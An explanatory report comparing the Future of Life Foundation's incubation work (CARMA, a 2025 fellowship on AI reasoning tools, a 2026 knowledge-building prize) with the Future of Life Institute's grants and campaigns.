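Officially, the Institute campaigns, does research and makes grants, while the Foundation starts new organisations, but the division is less clear in practice. The Institute has also helped to start organisations, and the only one the Foundation is known to have launched itself is CARMA, a think tank. Since 2025 the Foundation's most visible work has been a programme on AI tools for human reasoning, which has produced more prototypes and prizes than organisations.

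The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes the Institute and the Foundation as affiliates with one mission. It lists the Institute's work as "research, advocacy, storytelling, outreach, and grant-making", and the Foundation's as "incubating new organizations and major projects". The phrase "major projects" is broad enough to cover a fellowship or a competition that never leads to an organisation.

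Elsewhere on the same page, the Institute words its own mission differently: to "advocate for a human future". The Future of Life Foundation did not mention advocacy when it described its mission and plans to job applicants.

### How incubation differs from a grant

The Foundation described its method in a job advertisement for someone to lead its search for founders. Once its researchers had found a gap and decided what should fill it, the recruiter would learn their research well enough to explain it, identify people with the right skills, and try to persuade them that founding the organisation was a good use of their careers. The recruits would then develop the Foundation's research into their own proposal. If the proposal was convincing, the Foundation would give them "substantial runway", enough money to operate for some time before raising more, and would help with operations.

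In grant-making, by contrast, the applicant usually brings the idea and the team, and the funder decides whether to pay. The Institute makes many of its grants this way, by publishing a request for proposals on a topic and choosing among the replies.

Suppose both bodies decided that too few people were working on the security of AI hardware. The Institute would invite proposals and fund the best. The Foundation would decide what kind of organisation was missing, perhaps a testing laboratory, and look for an engineer to found it.

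The Institute and the Foundation differ less at the start and end of the process. Aguirre told Filan that the Institute also identifies important work that lacks money and designs a programme around it. It sometimes gives its partners practical help, such as communications or media production. The Foundation adds a plan for a specific organisation and a search for someone to run it.

Those are the parts that take a lot of work. A founder search can take months and end with nobody suitable, leaving the Foundation with only an idea. The Foundation admitted in the advertisement that it lacked the expertise in this kind of recruitment to know what would work, and offered $125,000 to $200,000 or more for someone to help it find out.

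### CARMA

Aguirre told Filan that the Foundation had so far launched one organisation, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which he described as "a technical AI policy shop".

CARMA calls itself a "research and policy think tank". It studies what happens when a new AI capability reaches the public, and what determines whether people use it mainly to build or to destroy. It also draws on cognitive science and the theory of complex systems to look for ways to restrain or control powerful general-purpose AI agents that are hard to align, meaning hard to give the goals their developers intend. CARMA argues in its *About Us* that no single safeguard will be enough, so it works on technical, governance and security measures that could back each other up.

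Richard Mallah, who joined the Institute when it launched in 2014, founded and heads CARMA. According to CARMA's *Our Team*, he is also the Institute's part-time principal AI safety strategist, a role that includes advocacy as well as research. Tech Policy Press' *Richard Mallah*, a contributor's profile from CARMA's early days, introduces him first as an Institute researcher and then as the leader of the "new" centre. By April 2025, the Singapore conference SCAI was introducing him as CARMA's executive director and founder (*Richard MALLAH*, 2025).

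CARMA is a poor test of the hardest step in the Foundation's method, finding and persuading founders, because Mallah had been Aguirre's colleague for about a decade. It is also unclear whose idea CARMA was. Mallah may have taken up a plan the Foundation had already researched, or he may have brought his own, which would make the arrangement closer to an ordinary grant.

CARMA's fiscal sponsor is Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a California charity. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages money for a project with no tax exemption of its own. Donors can deduct their gifts to the sponsor, which typically handles payroll and accounts in return for a percentage of the money. This lets a new group start work without first setting up a charity and waiting for the tax authorities to approve it.

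The Foundation is itself a charity, so it could in principle have housed CARMA. Using an outside sponsor instead spares the Foundation's small staff the paperwork and puts some legal distance between the Foundation and CARMA. It also makes the money harder to trace, because a grant for CARMA would normally appear in the donor's tax return under the sponsor's name.

### Fewer launches than planned

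The start date of the Foundation's five-year plan is unclear. If it began in 2024, its target of three to five organisations a year amounts to nine to fifteen by the end of 2026.

The known total is far below that. Aguirre told Filan only about CARMA, a conservation project that the Foundation had inherited, and "a bunch of things in the hopper". There is no record of a later launch on the scale of CARMA. The true count may be higher, because some small groups that grew out of the Foundation's fellowship may since have become organisations, but even a generous count is unlikely to reach nine.

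The Foundation called the plan tentative, and with a staff of two it could hardly have run several founder searches at once. It had also told applicants that it might take on other activities, including "incubating promising founders", which is close to what it did next.

### The fellowship on AI for human reasoning

In 2025 the Foundation ran a 12-week fellowship for 30 people, from 14 July to 3 October, with a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* described the programme as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Fellows would choose a problem, plan an approach and build a prototype, with advice from specialists. At the end they would present their work to possible funders, including the Foundation.

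The subject was AI tools that help people understand complicated situations and act together. The Foundation argues that advanced AI may change the world so quickly that leaders misread events or fail to coordinate, and that either mistake could end in catastrophe. Better tools might let rivals see the same facts and make agreements, which could slow a race in which each side cuts corners for fear of the other. The Foundation thought such tools "could be decisive in averting existential risk". Its researcher Oliver Sourbut gave examples on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, including collective fact-checking, scenario planning and standards for honest reasoning by AI systems.

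Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says its work on AI tools for "existential security" informed the Foundation's call for fellows.

The fellowship reversed the order of the original method. The Foundation first chose a field and a group of people, then left them to work out what to build. It hoped that some projects would "grow into new organizations", but did not decide in advance which ones. The fellowship was also much cheaper. Each fellow received a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, for a total of $750,000 to $1.5 million. That is about what a single organisation would have received if the Foundation had divided its opening budget among the 15 to 25 organisations in its plan.

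Someone writing on the Foundation's behalf told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several projects from the 2025 fellowship group were continuing, and that the Foundation was supporting several of them. They added that it was "currently uncertain" whether there would be another fellowship.

In the same exchange, the reader raised a serious difficulty for the whole programme by asking whether people would trust the underlying AI models not to be subtly biased. The respondent accepted that lack of trust might hold back some uses, but expected to find and fix problems along the way, helped by tests of how honestly a model reasons. The reader then added that even a perfectly fair tool might look left-biased to half the public and right-biased to the other half, and suggested building a new language model with fully public training data.

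### The 2026 competition

The Foundation stayed with this subject in 2026, announcing a competition with about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge on difficult questions. Entries were due by 19 July. The Foundation wanted methods that could take in many conflicting sources, record how their claims support or contradict each other, and help readers decide what to believe.

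It set three test cases that are hard in different ways. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute, and six statistical analyses of the same evidence had given answers 23 orders of magnitude apart. The question of whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole is almost settled, so the task was to show what supports the conclusion that it is safe. The health effects of eggs are an everyday question, and much of the difficulty is deciding exactly what to ask.

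Prizes ran from $5,000 to $50,000. The Foundation estimated a 75% chance that a winner of the top prize would be offered further paid work. It does not appear to have published the results.

A prize is further from the original method than a fellowship, because entrants did not have to found anything. The prize was also partly for the Foundation's own benefit, since the Foundation hoped to use the winning tools to set its priorities. It wrote that good work could therefore "move millions of dollars per year", which is one of the few public hints of how much money it expects to influence.

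The Foundation funds other people's work through the competition and its support for former fellows, although this is officially the Institute's role. It is unclear how much of this money is grants, because the public charity databases do not have the Foundation's tax returns for these years.

### Two projects that began at the Institute

Nearly every step in starting Wise Ancestors, the conservation project that the Foundation took over, happened elsewhere.

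The idea came from Aguirre and David Haussler, a genomics professor at the same university, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Genomics Institute faculty and staff help create non-profit to center Indigenous Knowledge* (2024). They feared species were dying out before anyone had recorded their genomes, and they proposed a non-profit to help sequence and store as many as possible. Haussler recruited Ann Pace, who had worked with him for more than 20 years, as executive director.

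The founding team then broadened the plan. Wise Ancestors raises money for "Conservation Challenges", each focused on a particular species. Each challenge funds genetic sequencing and storage, as well as a conservation project run by an Indigenous or local community. The pilot species were the Bermuda cedar and two South American birds.

Wise Ancestors' early money came from the Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Wise Ancestors* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $1,113,685, and its *Wise Ancestors* (2024) lists another $106,000 for a pilot and initial funding, for a total of about $1.22 million. When UC Santa Cruz announced the launch in December 2024, it credited the Institute with part of the pilot's funding and did not mention the Foundation.

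So the Foundation did not find the gap, design Wise Ancestors, recruit its leader or provide its known early funding. It may have given operational help later, which is part of incubation, but Aguirre did not say what the takeover involved. Wise Ancestors is better evidence that the Institute was already incubating organisations than that the Foundation was meeting its target.

The Windfall Trust followed a similar path, and the Foundation's role in it is even harder to identify. The Trust grew out of a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would legally commit in advance to share profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world economic output for a single company. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would hold this money for everyone on Earth and pay out an income, starting with the poorest. The Institute researched the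 fund's legal structure, investments and payments, and in late 2024 it was turning the work into a separate non-profit.

By then the Foundation had been operating for a year or more, and its stated purpose was to turn ideas into new organisations. Yet the project's leader, Anna Yelizarova, was an Institute employee, and the Institute's page *Anna Yelizarova* lists "non profit incubation" among her duties there. The Institute presented the spin-out as its own and did not mention the Foundation. The only visible link between the Foundation and the spin-out is Aguirre, who has sat on the boards of both and of the Institute.

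An outsider, Adrian Brown, who had been the founding director of the Centre for Public Impact in London, later took charge of the Trust. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him the Trust's founder and chief executive. It describes the Trust as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for the economic effects of AI, a more immediate task than running a global fund. The Foundation had promised to research ideas in-house and hand them to recruited leaders, but in this case the Institute seems to have done it.

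### The Institute's grants and campaigns

The Institute works on a much larger scale than the Foundation. It gave $26.7 million in grants in 2025, up from $7.3 million in 2024 and more than the $25 million it had used to set up the Foundation.

Some of this money pays for research, and some goes to groups that try to change policy or public opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes "Unmasking AI", a project that examines the ties between large technology companies and governments and aims to influence regulation. The Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), published in July 2026, lists a grant of $1,950,000 in general support for the professional association. Its *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), published on the same day, lists $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI".

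The Institute also campaigns under its own name. It publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades leading AI companies on their safety practices, and released a new edition in summer 2026. In March 2026 it announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Hardin wrote in the Institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), that the backers came from across the political spectrum and wanted to define the goals of a "pro-human movement". The backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

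The Future of Life Institute's grants and campaigns sometimes involve the same organisations. The Institute for Family Studies, which received the $550,000, also signed the declaration. The Future of Life Institute has not said when it awarded the grant, so it is unclear whether the money came before the signature, and the two organisations may simply agree.

### Does the Foundation take part in the campaigns?

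There is little sign that the Foundation does advocacy. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations that coordinates policy work and messaging, names Aguirre as one of its co-founders, but lists him as a co-founder of the Institute and not as president of the Foundation. The Foundation asked people to build tools in its fellowship and competition, and neither announcement called for a law or a pause in AI development.

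CARMA comes closer to politics because it works on policy strategy and its head, Mallah, also has advocacy duties at the Institute. But a think tank can recommend policies without joining a public campaign, and Mallah's work for both organisations does not mean that CARMA shares the Institute's positions.

Distance from the Future of Life Institute's advocacy is useful to the Foundation, particularly for its recent work. People who disagree about the origin of Covid-19 are more likely to trust a tool for weighing the evidence if its sponsor is not also campaigning on contested questions. But the Institute does not give this distance as a reason for the split when it describes who does what. The Foundation also took up that recent work about three years after it was formed, so the benefit cannot explain why the founders set up a second charity in 2022.
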